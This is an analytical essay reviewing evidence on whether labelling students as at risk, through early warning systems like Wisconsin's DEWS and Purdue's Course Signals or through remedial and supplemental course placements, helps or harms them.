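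Age may explain why the Danish and Massachusetts results differ. A nine-year-old who is behind in maths has years to catch up and parents who can help, while a fourteen-year-old with a first Warning has less time and may take it as a sign that college is not for them. But the two studies also differ in country, outcome and method, so age may not be the reason.

How people respond also depends on whether the rating tells them something new. Students who already know they are failing learn little from a flag, while those who expected to do well may be shocked or not believe it. Foote and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are slower to change their views of themselves after bad news than after good. That would protect some students from discouragement, but it would also make a warning less useful. Students who accept the rating as a judgement on their worth, as in self-stigma,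 are probably the least likely to respond by working harder.

People sometimes respond usefully to a rating by making a different choice. Brownstein describes an experiment by Bobba and Frisancho with students from poor neighbourhoods of Mexico City who were about to choose a secondary school. Some took a mock admissions exam and learned their scores. High scorers became more likely to choose academic schools, and low scorers became more likely to choose vocational or technical ones. The proportion who graduated on time was 8 percentage points higher among students who learned their scores than among those who had no mock exam. A low score may have helped some students find a school they could finish, but it may also have put off others who would have managed at an academic school.

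## Are students flagged by working systems better or worse off?

The test labels in Massachusetts and Michigan came with no official help. An early warning system is supposed to bring help, so evaluations usually measure the combined effect of the label and the support. The best-documented case is Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which rated the state's middle school students for about ten years.

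### Wisconsin's system

Most students in Wisconsin graduate on time, but the rate varies widely by race. In 2022 it was 94 per cent for White students, 82 per cent for Hispanic students and 71 per cent for Black students, according to *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) by The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology. The Markup traces DEWS to a failed budget request. In 2011 the state's education department asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts, but the governor cut that money, along with most of $800 million in other school funding. The department began piloting DEWS in 2012, so schools got warnings without the grants that might have paid for a response.

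*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's inputs included test scores, attendance, suspensions, changes of school, disability, gender, race and whether the family's income was low enough for free or cheaper school lunches. It also used facts about a student's classmates, such as their average test scores and the percentage who were not White.

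The model used these records to give each student a score from 0 to 100, the estimated chance of graduating within four years of starting high school. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the department set a threshold of 78.5 and gave each score a margin of error, which was about 3 points for most students. It labelled students high risk if their whole range fell below 78.5, low risk if it fell above, and moderate risk otherwise.

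| Label | Usual score | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (red) | Below 75.5 | 11% | Under 70% |
| Moderate risk (yellow) | 75.5 to 81.5 | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk (green) | Above 81.5 | 83% | 97% |

Twice a year, schools received a list of their students with a colour beside each name. The dashboard also rated attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results separately. For example, a student who had missed more than 20 days was rated high risk for attendance. Unlike a single score, these ratings gave staff some idea of what to do.

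Schools used the lists very differently. One high school used its list to arrange friendly home visits. In Racine, middle schools used DEWS to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. This looks much more like the separation in Link and Phelan's definition of stigma. Many staff had little guidance. One superintendent told The Markup, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'"

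It is also unclear how many schools used the lists. Perdomo and colleagues found that about two-thirds of districts logged on to the dashboard at least once a year, but only 38 per cent of the 80 districts that answered The Markup's informal survey said they used the predictions. Logging on doesn't show that anyone treated a student differently as a result.

### How the labels could be accurate and usually wrong

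Using state figures, The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong about 74 per cent of the students it predicted would not graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues concluded that DEWS accurately sorted students by their risk of dropping out. Both are right, as in the invented district described earlier. Students with a red label were about ten times as likely as those with a green one to graduate late or not at all, but most of them still graduated on time.

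The threshold made many of these false alarms inevitable. A student with a score of 75 got a red label despite a predicted three in four chance of graduating.

The scores were too pessimistic. The department told schools that a student with a score of 60 resembled earlier students of whom 60 per cent had graduated on time. In the records that Perdomo and colleagues analysed, about 80 per cent of non-White students with that score graduated, as did about 80 per cent of White students with a score of only about 35.

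Perdomo and colleagues call this error "benign" because schools mainly used the scores to rank students, and students with higher scores did graduate more often. That seems too generous. A counsellor who takes a score of 35 at face value will think the student probably won't graduate, when the student's actual chance of graduating is four in five. If teachers' expectations affect results even slightly, an error of that size could do some harm.

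### Two kinds of racial error

The Markup also reported that the false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. This seems to conflict with Perdomo and colleagues' finding that the scores were more accurate for non-White students. Among students with the same score, White students were more likely to graduate, so a red label should have been a false alarm more often for them.

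The likely explanation is that "false-alarm rate" can mean two things. It can be the percentage of flagged students who graduate, or the percentage of graduates who had been flagged. An invented example with two groups of 1,000 students shows how far apart these can be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students flagged | 50 | 500 |
| Flagged students who graduate | 40 | 325 |
| All students who graduate | 940 | 775 |
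| Percentage of flagged students who graduate | 80% | 65% |
| Percentage of graduates who had been flagged | 4% | 42% |

A flag is more often wrong in group A, but successful students in group B are about ten times as likely to have been flagged. The 42-point gap between Black and White students in Wisconsin makes sense only as a difference in the share of successful students who were flagged. This measure also matters more for stigma, because it shows how often capable students in each group were labelled at risk.

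The other error could have deprived Black and Hispanic students of help. Among students with an equal chance of graduating, White students had lower scores, so a school that worked up from the bottom of its list would have reached the White students first. The system could therefore give non-White students more than their share of the labels while also putting them behind equally needy White students for support. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether schools followed the ranking closely enough for this to happen.

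### What students thought of it

The students The Markup interviewed were surprised to learn that DEWS existed. Christopher Lyons, a Black student who had graduated the year before, said it made students of colour feel "like they're separated". Kennise Perry, who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, credited her success to people who gave her a second chance. She objected that DEWS was instead "already labeling" students.

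Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at a high school near Milwaukee, later wrote about DEWS. Newton thought the words "high risk" would discourage students who were already struggling. Townsend wanted the state to use the data to improve schools like those she had attended in the north of the city. Both were reacting to a reporter's description of the system, which they hadn't known about while it was rating them. Their reactions therefore show how students might feel about a red label, but not how one affected Townsend or Newton.

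Townsend also writes that her counsellor would not recommend her for Advanced Placement courses after a year in which her grades went up and down. This warning had nothing to do with an algorithm, so removing DEWS would not have prevented it. Her parents and Newton encouraged her to apply anyway, and she was enjoying two of the courses when she wrote the article.

The state withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, about six months after The Markup's investigation. In a letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction said it was pausing DEWS and a related system for college and career readiness while it explored tools to meet schools' current needs. It did not mention race or false alarms. Schools were to keep using their own local data to prevent dropout, so students could still be flagged without DEWS.

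### Students on either side of the red label

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the red label made a difference by comparing students just below the cut-off, who were labelled high risk, with those just above it, who were labelled moderate. Researchers used the same method, regression discontinuity, to study test labels. The two groups were similar in attendance, racial make-up and family income. The main analysis covered 1,888 students within one point of the cut-off, all from districts where someone logged on to the dashboard at least once a year.

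Students with the red label were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of nearly 12. The estimate is 5.7 percentage points for students within half a point of the cut-off and 2.4 percentage points for those within two points, and both intervals include zero.

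A gain of 5 points would be impressive, since it is about the difference between a school that outperforms 35 per cent of Wisconsin's schools and one that outperforms 85 per cent. But the result has very different possible explanations. The red label may have done nothing, in which case the gain is due to chance. It may have brought students some useful help. Or the help may have added 10 points while the label took away 5. In the notation used earlier, the study estimates *s* − *h*, so it can't separate the last two.

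The study was too small to show even whether the combined effect was positive. Given its margin of error, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain only if the gain was at least about 10 points. Few school programmes achieve that much, so the study could easily have missed a realistic benefit.

Both groups in this comparison had a warning beside their names, one yellow and one red, so the study measures the effect of a worse label rather than of being flagged at all. Perdomo and colleagues also compared moderate with low risk and found a gain of 2.2 points, which could again have been due to chance. Many students seem not to have known about DEWS, so any harm probably came through staff, and the study provides little evidence about self-stigma.

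The results for particular groups are no clearer. The estimated gain was almost zero for girls, 1.8 points for non-White students and 2.8 points for students who qualified for free or cheaper lunches. All three estimates are below the overall one, which is disappointing for a system meant to close gaps, but they are too imprecise to show that these students gained less.

Perdomo and colleagues ran another test, based on the idea of performative prediction. If DEWS forecasts changed what happened to students, adding them to the records used to produce them should improve predictions of graduation. Adding them made virtually no difference. However, the same records nearly always led to the same forecast, so there was little independent variation from which to detect an effect.

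The Markup's first reports were more negative. In April 2023, relying on an early draft of the study, it reported that DEWS had had "no effect" on the graduation rates of high-risk students. According to the September version, the system may have raised those rates, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. By then The Markup (2023) had also softened its wording, writing that the label "may not have helped students at all". Failing to find a clear benefit is a good reason to doubt a ten-year programme, but it isn't evidence that the programme had no effect.

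### Two trials in American high schools

Randomised trials aren't limited to students near a cut-off. The largest, *Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017), randomly assigned 37 high schools in the Midwest to adopt an early warning system and 36 to carry on as usual. The schools had 37,671 students in their first two years.

After a year, 10 per cent of students in the schools with the system were chronically absent, compared with 14 per cent in the others, and 21 per cent had failed at least one course, compared with 26 per cent. But suspensions did not change, and 14 per cent of students in each group had too few credits to be on track to graduate. Course failures could have fallen without changing the share of students short of credits if the system mostly prevented single failures among students who were not far behind.

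The cause of the improvement is hard to identify. Almost all the schools struggled to carry out the programme. Schools that had adopted it were more likely to have a team responsible for at-risk students, but they did not look at their data more often or offer more kinds of help. They may have been better at choosing which students to help. Teachers may also have become more reluctant to fail a student whom their colleagues were trying to help, in which case course failures would drop without students learning more.

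The trial compared whole schools, so its results include students who were never flagged. Faria and colleagues don't report in their summary whether flagged students knew they had been flagged. The results make it unlikely that the system seriously harmed students on average in its first year, though some flagged students may still have done worse.

The other trial, published by Mac Iver and colleagues in 2019, covered 41 high schools in a southern state. *Overview and Evaluation of an Early Warning Indicator and Intervention System* (Davis and Mac Iver, 2022) reports that 20 of the schools got a half-time "promotion coach". The coach looked for ninth-graders with poor attendance, bad behaviour or failed courses, and ran a team of staff to help them. This cost about $44,000 per school per year, according to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the U.S. Department of Education.

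The odds of being chronically absent were about a fifth lower in schools with a coach, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the schools and students. The unadjusted rates were almost identical, at 16.5 and 16.6 per cent, so this result depends on the adjustments. The coaches had no significant effect on whether students passed their courses. In schools with a coach, 70 per cent of students failed no courses, compared with 73 per cent in the others.

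All 41 schools could see the state's early warning data, with or without a coach. The trial therefore comes closer to testing the support than the flag, and the support was weak. Many students in the schools with a coach must have realised that someone was worried about them, because 15 of the coaches regularly talked with students individually. But the researchers did not vary what students were told, so they could not test whether that mattered.

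### Telling the counsellor or telling the student

*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised experiment at a large Dutch university in which a system gave counsellors information about individual students' risk. The system identified at-risk students accurately, but counselling with this information did not reduce dropout or improve grades in the first year.

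The Dutch system sent its warnings to counsellors, not students, though a student who got an unexpected invitation might have guessed that they had been flagged. As in Wisconsin, any effect of the label would have come mainly through staff. There is no sign in the result that the information made counsellors give up on students, but better-directed help could have cancelled out a small harm. Plak and colleagues suggest that counsellors also needed advice on what to do about poor academic performance.

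Course Signals, which Purdue University in Indiana introduced in 2007, was far more open with students. It rated each student using their marks so far, their use of the course website, their academic history and some background information. Each student saw their rating as a red, yellow or green light on the course page, often with a message from the instructor.

In 2012 Kimberly Arnold and Matthew Pistilli of Purdue reported that students who took courses using Course Signals were much more likely to stay at the university, especially if they took two or more. The figures made the system famous. The following year Michael Caulfield, a writer on educational technology, pointed out that cause and effect might be reversed, because students who stay longer take more courses and so have more chances to take one that uses the system.

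Suppose 1,000 students start university, 300 leave after the first year, and the lights have no effect on anyone. Each year, half of the students happen to take one course with the lights. Of the 300 who left, 150 took one such course and 150 took none. They could not have taken two, because they were there for only a year. Of the 700 who stayed, 175 took none, 350 took one and 175 took two. The university would then find that 54 per cent of students who took no such courses stayed, compared with 70 per cent of those who took one and 100 per cent of those who took two.

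Alfred Essa, who worked on learning analytics for an educational publisher, made the same point with a simulation in which students received chocolates at random. Those who got more chocolates seemed more likely to stay. A fair comparison would look only at the courses students had taken by a fixed date, such as the end of the first term, and then count who was still enrolled later.

Purdue also reported better grades in courses that used the lights. Caulfield's objection doesn't apply to those figures, but instructors chose whether to use Course Signals, and the ones who did may have been paying more attention to their students anyway. The retention figures are not good evidence that the lights helped or that a public red light is harmless, because the error Caulfield objected to could hide a loss as easily as create a false gain.

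### When a warning leads students to withdraw

In 2014, Sandeep Jayaprakash and colleagues reported a more troubling result from a test of an early alert system at several American colleges. They compared three groups of at-risk students. One group received messages warning that they might not complete the course. Another received the warnings and an invitation to an online support service with extra materials and contact with mentors. The third received neither.

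The students who were warned finished with slightly better grades, but more of them withdrew from the course. The online support made little difference beyond the warning. Because the students knew about the warning and many got no substantial help, this is some of the most direct evidence of how seeing a flag affects a student.

The withdrawals may partly explain the better grades. Suppose 60 of 100 students would pass with an average mark of 75 and the other 40 would fail with an average of 45, for an overall average of 63. If a warning persuades 10 of the students who would fail to withdraw, the average among those left rises to 65 even though nobody has learned any more.

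Withdrawing may be sensible. At most American colleges, a student who withdraws before the deadline avoids a failing grade, which would lower their average, and can spend the time on courses they still have a chance of passing. But they may lose the fees, and taking fewer courses can reduce their financial aid. A student who withdraws because of a false alarm loses a course they would have passed with a bit more work.

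Whether the warnings did more good than harm depends on who withdrew. If 60 per cent of flagged students would have passed, and those who withdrew were typical of the group, most withdrawals were mistakes. If mainly the students furthest behind withdrew, most withdrawals were good decisions. Students have information that is missing from the model's data, such as whether they can cut their hours at work, so they may choose better than chance. But students who doubt that they belong at college may be the quickest to take a warning as a reason to leave.

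Researchers could find out whether the warning was good advice by following the students for longer. If it was, those who withdrew should later pass the course or one that suits them better, and students who were warned should earn at least as many degrees as those who were not. A higher average grade at the end of term can't show whether this happened. Colleges also have a reason to prefer end-of-term results, because the pass rate rises when weak students withdraw.

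Most programmes at Dutch universities expel first-year students who earn too few credits, partly to steer them towards something more suitable. Research reported in Erasmus Magazine found that most of these students enrolled in the same subject again. Expulsion is much harsher than a warning, but the finding is a reason to doubt that students who leave early have usually realised they chose the wrong course.

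*Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Han and colleagues in which alerts from instructors were associated with fewer withdrawals and higher grades. The study did not randomise who received alerts, so instructors may have sent them to students they thought likely to respond.

### Newer evaluations

Susnjak and colleagues also evaluated a system at Massey University in New Zealand, where a model estimates daily how likely each student is to complete their degree. Between 2022 and 2024, support staff used the scores to decide whom to contact by email, phone or text. The researchers compared 1,859 students who got support with others on the same degree who had similar scores and backgrounds but no recorded support.

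Supported students failed 0.78 fewer courses that year, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.34. They also seemed to withdraw from slightly fewer courses and get further through their degrees, but both differences could have been due to chance. Students in both groups had risk scores, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of the support. Students contacted by staff knew the university was concerned about them, though Susnjak and colleagues don't report whether anyone mentioned the prediction.

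The main result is open to doubt because the two groups were apparently less similar than the researchers intended. By the end of the year in which they got support, supported students had failed 3.6 fewer courses over their whole time at university than the comparison group, but only 0.78 courses of that difference arose that year. Most of the rest must have existed beforehand, because few of the students had received support in earlier years. The supported students may therefore have been heading for a better year anyway.

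A randomised trial that Susnjak and colleagues describe is more convincing. In 2020 Herodotou and colleagues reported on students whose predicted chance of completing was between 31 and 40 per cent. They randomly chose some of these students to receive a motivational message or call, and significantly more of that group stayed. Everyone in the trial had a similar forecast and only the contact differed, so the gain came almost entirely from the support. This suggests friendly contact can help students with poor forecasts, whatever they guess about the reason for it.

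Dai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Analytics for Early Identification of At-Risk Students and Feedback Intervention*, used a model to find students likely to fail a programming course at Monash University in Australia, then emailed them in the fifth and eighth weeks. The emails listed how much time each student had spent on the course website and which activities they had missed. To try to avoid labelling the students, the researchers did not tell them that they were at risk or that a model had made a prediction about them.

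Within two weeks, more than 30 per cent of these students opened activities they had previously ignored. But there was no comparison group, and the first email went out just before the mid-term assessment, when many students would have started catching up anyway. Only 9 per cent answered a survey about the emails. Most of them were satisfied, but students who felt insulted or had already given up were probably less likely to reply. Dai and colleagues note that earlier trials of emails to at-risk students had found no significant effect on dropout.

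Another evaluation from 2025, by Alalawi and colleagues, covers a course at the University of Newcastle in Australia. They report that more students passed after teachers began using a system to monitor progress, and that those with the weakest school results gained the most. Average marks and withdrawals did not change significantly. But the study compared students from 2021 with those from 2019, and the pandemic had changed teaching and assessment considerably in between.

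In other places, the students with the greatest need gained the least. Education Week describes a Harvard study of one large American school district, where an early warning system improved attendance, but not among students from low-income families. It also helped only once students were already chronically absent, although an early warning is meant to come before that point. Curtin University in Australia likewise found in a randomised trial that the same support did not work for all of its struggling first-year students.

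## Is "supplemental" support less harmful than "remedial" support?

Colleges traditionally sent new students who scored below a cut-off on a placement test to remedial courses. Many colleges have since dropped the word "remedial", and some have replaced the courses with extra help that they call "supplemental". Colleges usually changed much more than the word, so when students do better under the new arrangement, the gentler word may not be the reason.

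### What the names refer to

A remedial course teaches material below college level. Students pay for it, but it doesn't count towards a degree, and they usually have to pass it before they can take the college-level course in the same subject. *Development, Discouragement, or Diversion?* (Scott-Clayton and Rodriguez, 2012) reports that about half of American undergraduates take at least one. Many don't expect to. The University of Texas at Austin's *Community College Students Arrive Unprepared, Says Study* (2016) describes a survey in which 86 per cent of community college students thought they were academically prepared for college, but 67 per cent needed remedial courses, as did 40 per cent of those who reported an A average at high school.

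"Developmental" is a later, more optimistic name for the same courses. It suggests that students' skills will grow, but the courses still carry no credit towards a degree. *Less Acceptable Terms for Students*, a glossary for educators, advises against both "remedial student" and "developmental student" because they divide people into two kinds. It points out that a student may need a lot of help at one college and none at another, so the need for help isn't a fixed trait.

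A corequisite course lets students take a college-level class without first finishing a remedial one. In 2007 Peter Adams, who taught at the Community College of Baltimore County, let students skip remedial English and join the ordinary first-year class if they also took a one-hour companion class, according to Georgetown University's *A better way to bring students’ skills up to college level*. Researchers such as Coca, Daugherty and Miller still call this "corequisite remediation", though students may hear a different term.

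Supplemental Instruction (SI) is a particular programme of group study sessions attached to a difficult course.

| | Who gets the help | Is it compulsory? | Does the course count towards a degree? | Who else is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedial or developmental course | Students below a cut-off | Usually | No | Other students below the cut-off |
| Corequisite course | Students below a cut-off | Usually | Yes | Usually a mixed main class, with separate support |
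| Supplemental Instruction | Anyone taking the course | No | Yes | Students of all abilities |

People use "supplemental" loosely for both corequisite support and SI. Only corequisite support requires labelling students, because its companion class is reserved for those below the cut-off.

### High-risk courses instead of high-risk students

Deanna Martin created Supplemental Instruction at the University of Missouri-Kansas City in 1973, according to Lehman College's *History of Supplemental Instruction*, though Martin's own account says 1974. The university had given Martin $7,000 to reduce the number of minority students dropping out of its schools of medicine, pharmacy and dentistry. Inside Higher Ed reports that the first sessions were for an anatomy class in the dental school. The courses were very hard and most students in these schools had excellent high school records, so it would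 have been odd to treat them as weak.

In *Supplemental Instruction*, Martin and Arendale (1992) define a high-risk course as one in which at least 30 per cent of students get a D or an F or withdraw. They argue that high-risk courses are easier to identify than high-risk students, because a course's failure rate often changes little from term to term, while entrance exams often predict poorly how a student will do in a particular subject. A student who has already done well in the course attends all the lectures again and leads at least three study sessions a week. The group reviews the material, and the leader shows how to take notes and prepare for tests.

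Martin and Arendale deliberately avoided giving Supplemental Instruction (SI) a "remedial image". Sessions start in the first week, before anyone has failed anything, and leaders don't tell the instructor who attends. To introduce the programme, leaders often tell the class how much better last year's participants did, then ask who is interested. The stronger students usually raise their hands first and the weaker ones follow. The University of Missouri-Kansas City's International Center for Supplemental Instruction still describes SI as "a non-remedial approach to learning".

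But the university did flag individual students. Its registrar gave academic advisers a list of new students who were in the bottom third both on entrance exams and in their high school class. Advisers urged these students to take one or two courses with SI and kept the hour of the SI session free in their timetables. Other students in the session had no way of knowing who was on the list, though, and those on it could say no.

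Martin and Arendale also admit that SI has not worked for students who can't read, write or take notes at high school level, and that it works least well when attached to a remedial class. SI therefore avoids the stigma of remedial courses partly because it doesn't teach the basic skills they cover. A college that replaced all its remedial courses with SI would still need a way to teach students who can't follow the lectures.

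### Why the students who attend do better

Students who go to Supplemental Instruction (SI) get better results. At Kansas City in 1990–91, 16 per cent of those who attended got a D or an F or withdrew, compared with 31 per cent of their classmates who didn't attend. But attendance is voluntary, and the students who choose to go are probably more motivated than those who don't.

Martin and Arendale tried to allow for this in the spring of 1991. On the first day of class, they asked 644 students how much they wanted to attend. On the last day, they asked those who never went to explain why. They could then identify students who had been keen to go but said a job or another class had prevented them.

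| Group | Got a D or an F, or withdrew | Average grade (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Attended SI | 16.7% | 2.45 |
| Keen to attend, but had a clash | 34.5% | 2.13 |
| Other students | 51.1% | 1.90 |

Keenness seems to explain only part of the difference. But a job that clashes with the sessions also leaves less time for studying alone, so the keen students who missed SI may also have had harder lives. Cause and effect may also be reversed, as with the coloured lights at Purdue, because students who withdraw early have had few chances to attend a session.

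More data of the same kind won't correct this bias. *Peer Group Library* describes a 1997 review in which Arendale and Martin covered 4,945 studies and 505,738 students. If keener students are more likely to attend at every college, the average of thousands of such comparisons will be precise but still too high.

A fairer test would include everyone in the course, whether or not they attended SI sessions. Martin and Arendale report that when a college stops offering SI, the rate of poor grades and withdrawals returns to its old level. This is better evidence, although other things can change at the same time. At one college, for example, a new instructor took over a course with SI, every student got an A on the first exam, and nobody came to the sessions after that.

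A randomised trial could show whether attending the support sessions raises grades, without forcing anyone to attend or turning anyone away. The college could offer a randomly chosen half of the class a small reward for attending, then compare the grades of everyone offered the reward with those of everyone else. Any difference would come from the extra attendance, as long as the reward affected grades in no other way.

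Martin and Arendale's attendance figures bear more directly on stigma. In 1989–90, 31 per cent of the students with the lowest entrance test scores attended, compared with 33 per cent of those with the highest. The sessions evidently weren't known as a place only for weak students. But the weaker students presumably needed more help, so embarrassment may still have kept some of them away. Advisers had also steered some of them towards these courses, which may have raised their attendance whatever the sessions were called.

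### Whether a remedial placement puts students off

Scott-Clayton and Rodriguez write that a remedial course might develop students' skills, discourage them by implying that they aren't "college material", or divert them into different classes. A single course could do all three.

Discouragement is easiest to detect between the placement test and the first day of class, when students know they have failed but the remedial course has not yet affected them. Martorell, McFarlin and Xue studied this period in Texas, using a regression discontinuity. Adams (2015), in *College Readiness*, reports that students just below the cut-off were no less likely to enrol than those just above it. This is surprising, because students who fail face a longer and more expensive route to a degree as well as the label. Martorell suggested that students may not fully understand what a remedial placement implies.

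Scott-Clayton and Rodriguez found much the same among about 100,000 students at six community colleges in one large city. Students who just failed the maths test were 2 percentage points less likely to enrol immediately than those who just passed, but the difference was gone after three years. The two groups were also about equally likely to drop out or earn a degree.

The main effect was on which courses they took. Students just below the maths cut-off were 27 percentage points more likely to take remedial maths, 8 points less likely ever to take college-level maths and 2 points less likely to earn at least a B in it. So about 2 of every 8 students who missed college-level maths as a result could have done well in it. The researchers found no sign that students had learned more from the remedial course, based on a proficiency exam required for graduation, though few students got far enough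 to take it.

Students fared much worse when colleges put them in remedial reading because they had narrowly failed a reading test, even though they had passed a harder writing test. Passing the harder test suggests that their reading score was a mistake. These students were 8 percentage points more likely to drop out than similar students who narrowly passed the reading test, and 5 points less likely to earn an associate degree (normally a two-year qualification) within three years. Up to 70 per cent of those who missed college-level English because of the placement could have earned at least a B in it.

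Scott-Clayton and Rodriguez regard this as evidence of discouragement, and they may be right, since a capable student has more reason to feel insulted by a remedial class. But the students may instead have left because they couldn't progress. Many other courses at these colleges required first-year English, so a remedial placement in reading held students back in subjects unrelated to reading.

Research in other states is mixed. Scott-Clayton and Rodriguez cite an earlier Texas study, by Martorell and McFarlin, in which students just below the cut-off completed fewer years of college. If the name "remedial" were the main problem, it should have put some people off enrolling. The harm appeared later, which points towards the courses, although some students may not feel the label until they start the course. In Ohio, Bettinger and Long found that remedial English made students less likely to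 drop out in their first year and remedial maths made them more likely to, even though both carried the same label.

### Skipping remedial algebra in New York

The strongest evidence for replacing remedial courses comes from *Should Students Assessed as Needing Remedial Mathematics Take College-Level Quantitative Courses Instead?* (Logue, Watanabe-Rose and Douglas, 2016), which reports a trial at three community colleges of the City University of New York. The trial randomly assigned 907 students who had failed the maths placement test to one of three courses. One group took remedial algebra, another took the same course with a two-hour workshop each week, and the third went straight into college-level statistics, also with a weekly workshop. None of the students planned to study a subject that required college algebra.

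To keep the teaching equal, the researchers had each of the 12 instructors teach one class of each kind and didn't reveal what result they hoped for. The table uses figures from Education Next's *Reforming Remediation*. The pass rates in the second row cover only the 717 students who were still in their assigned class after two weeks.

| | Algebra | Algebra with workshops | Statistics with workshops |
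|---|---|---|---|
| Not in their assigned class after two weeks | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Passed the course | 39% | 45% | 56% |
| Passed a college-level maths or statistics course within four semesters | 37% | 33% | 60% |

The workshops seem to have helped students pass algebra, but they may also have led some to leave. Of every 100 students assigned to algebra, about 32 stayed in their class and passed it, with or without the workshops. About 46 of every 100 did so in college-level statistics, which came with the same workshops. An extra two hours a week is a lot to ask of someone who will get no credit for the course. Students seemed to mind the extra hours much less when the class was college-level, which is a reason not to expect much from relabelling alone.

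The remedial route also loses students because it has more steps, and it would do so even if nobody felt any stigma. In 2012, 37 per cent of the university's community college students passed remedial algebra, 84 per cent of new students returned for the next term, and 68 per cent of those who then took statistics passed. Multiplying these figures gives a 21 per cent chance of passing statistics within two terms. Even if everyone who passed algebra came back and took statistics, the chance would be 25 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the students who took statistics straight away.

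In the trial, Logue and colleagues surveyed students' attitudes to maths at the start and end of the term. Those in statistics became more interested in maths and more convinced that it was useful, but the researchers report no significant rise in their confidence in their own ability. If escaping the stigma of the remedial label were the main reason for their success, one would expect their confidence to have risen. This is weak evidence, though, because only about half of the students answered.

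The name, subject and credit all changed at once. Critics could say that statistics is just easier to pass than algebra. Logue replies, in *The Original Experiment and Some Follow-Up Data*, that the two courses are too different to rank on a single scale of difficulty. That is fair, but it means that the pass rates can't show how much students gained just from avoiding a remedial class. Logue and colleagues also acknowledge that students who got into statistics may have worked harder because they felt they had won a lottery.

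Later results don't depend on how hard the two courses were. What Works Clearinghouse (2018), a federal service that reviews education research, compared the two groups that had workshops and found that 60 per cent of the statistics students were still enrolled a year later, against 51 per cent of the algebra students. In *Community College Students Assessed as Needing Mathematics Remediation*, Douglas, Logue and Watanabe-Rose compared seven years of results for the statistics group and the group that took algebra without workshops. After three years, 26 per cent of the statistics group had an associate degree, compared with 18 per cent of the algebra group. After five years, 13.5 per cent of the statistics group had a bachelor's degree, compared with 6.7 per cent of the algebra group.

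The gaps in degrees then narrowed. By the summer of 2020, 39 per cent of the statistics group and 34 per cent of the algebra group had an associate degree. For bachelor's degrees, the figures were 20 and 16 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Douglas describes the main benefit as speed in KQED's *Inside the perplexing study that's inspired college to drop remedial math*. The statistics group earned about $4,600 more on average in 2020, and the researchers' analysis suggests that finishing a degree sooner explains part of this gain.

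The results have been less impressive when remedial courses were replaced for everyone. According to FutureEd, a study of Tennessee's community colleges found that students passed more college courses after the state eliminated remedial classes, but the gain in credits soon faded. The change helped less than many people had hoped, especially for lower-achieving students. In New York, students with the lowest test scores gained as much as the others, but everyone in the trial had volunteered. A college that abolishes its remedial courses must also teach students who would not have volunteered.

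### When colleges hide the word "remedial"

A college can also keep a remedial course but stop calling it remedial. In 2002, Regina Deil-Amen and James Rosenbaum published a study of two-year colleges in the Midwest that did this. Deil-Amen (2011), in *Beyond Remedial Dichotomies*, recalls that the colleges gave remedial classes much the same names as other classes in the same subject. Students showed little sign of feeling stigmatised, but they didn't realise that the classes would not count towards their degrees and would make those degrees take longer.

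This is a serious harm. Suppose a degree requires 20 courses and a student plans to finish in four terms by taking 5 a term. In the first year, 3 of their 10 courses are remedial, but nobody makes clear that these don't count towards the degree. The student thinks they are halfway through when they have completed only 7 of the 20 courses. They will need at least one more term, with more fees and rent, and they find this out after paying for a year. If they had known at the start, they might have studied for a retest, chosen a shorter programme or decided that the degree wasn't worth the price.

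The finding also casts doubt on the reassuring results about enrolment. Martorell suspected that failing a placement test did not discourage students because nobody had told them plainly what it meant. The survey in which 86 per cent of students thought they were ready for college is consistent with that explanation. If so, the research shows that a vague remedial label does little to discourage people, and a clear one might discourage them more. Some of that discouragement would be a sensible reaction to accurate information about the time and money involved.

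Colleges were still doing this about a decade later. Deil-Amen found that Pima Community College in Arizona listed its maths courses without saying which were below college level. Pima's Math 122 was at a lower level than Math 112 at the nearby University of Arizona, so a student comparing the numbers would naturally have thought that Pima's course was harder. The numbering was inconsistent even though the university sent some of its own students to Pima for lower-level maths.

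Deil-Amen also interviewed students at the University of Arizona, many of whom had taken classes at Pima. Unlike the Midwestern students, they were very afraid of stigma. Nearly a quarter had avoided asking for help because they feared that they didn't belong in college or that others would think so. Ayanna, who was struggling in a large lecture class, didn't go to the professor because of the "bad stigma" attached to extra help. She felt this way without anyone calling the help remedial. Most of these students' classmates seemed to be coping, whereas at many community colleges most new students need remedial courses. Stigma may therefore depend more on where someone studies than on what the college calls the class.

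Hiding a course's remedial status may spare students some stigma, but it can also keep them from learning that the course earns no credit. The harm from stigma is uncertain and probably varies a lot from student to student, while the harm from not knowing about the credit is easy to predict and affects everyone who takes the course by mistake.

### Testing the name alone

Each of these studies changed more than the name. Martin changed who could attend and when the help began. Logue and colleagues changed the subject and the credit, and the Midwestern colleges changed how much students knew. The evidence for "supplemental" support mainly supports letting students earn credit sooner, and SI's results add some weaker support for opening help to everyone.

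The effect of the name would be fairly easy to test. A college could invite students to a free weekly workshop, calling it "remedial" in a randomly chosen half of the invitations and "supplemental" in the rest. The tutor, room and material would be the same, and both invitations would say the workshop was optional and earned no credit. If about 30 per cent of students would normally attend, researchers would need roughly 700 students for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 40 per cent.

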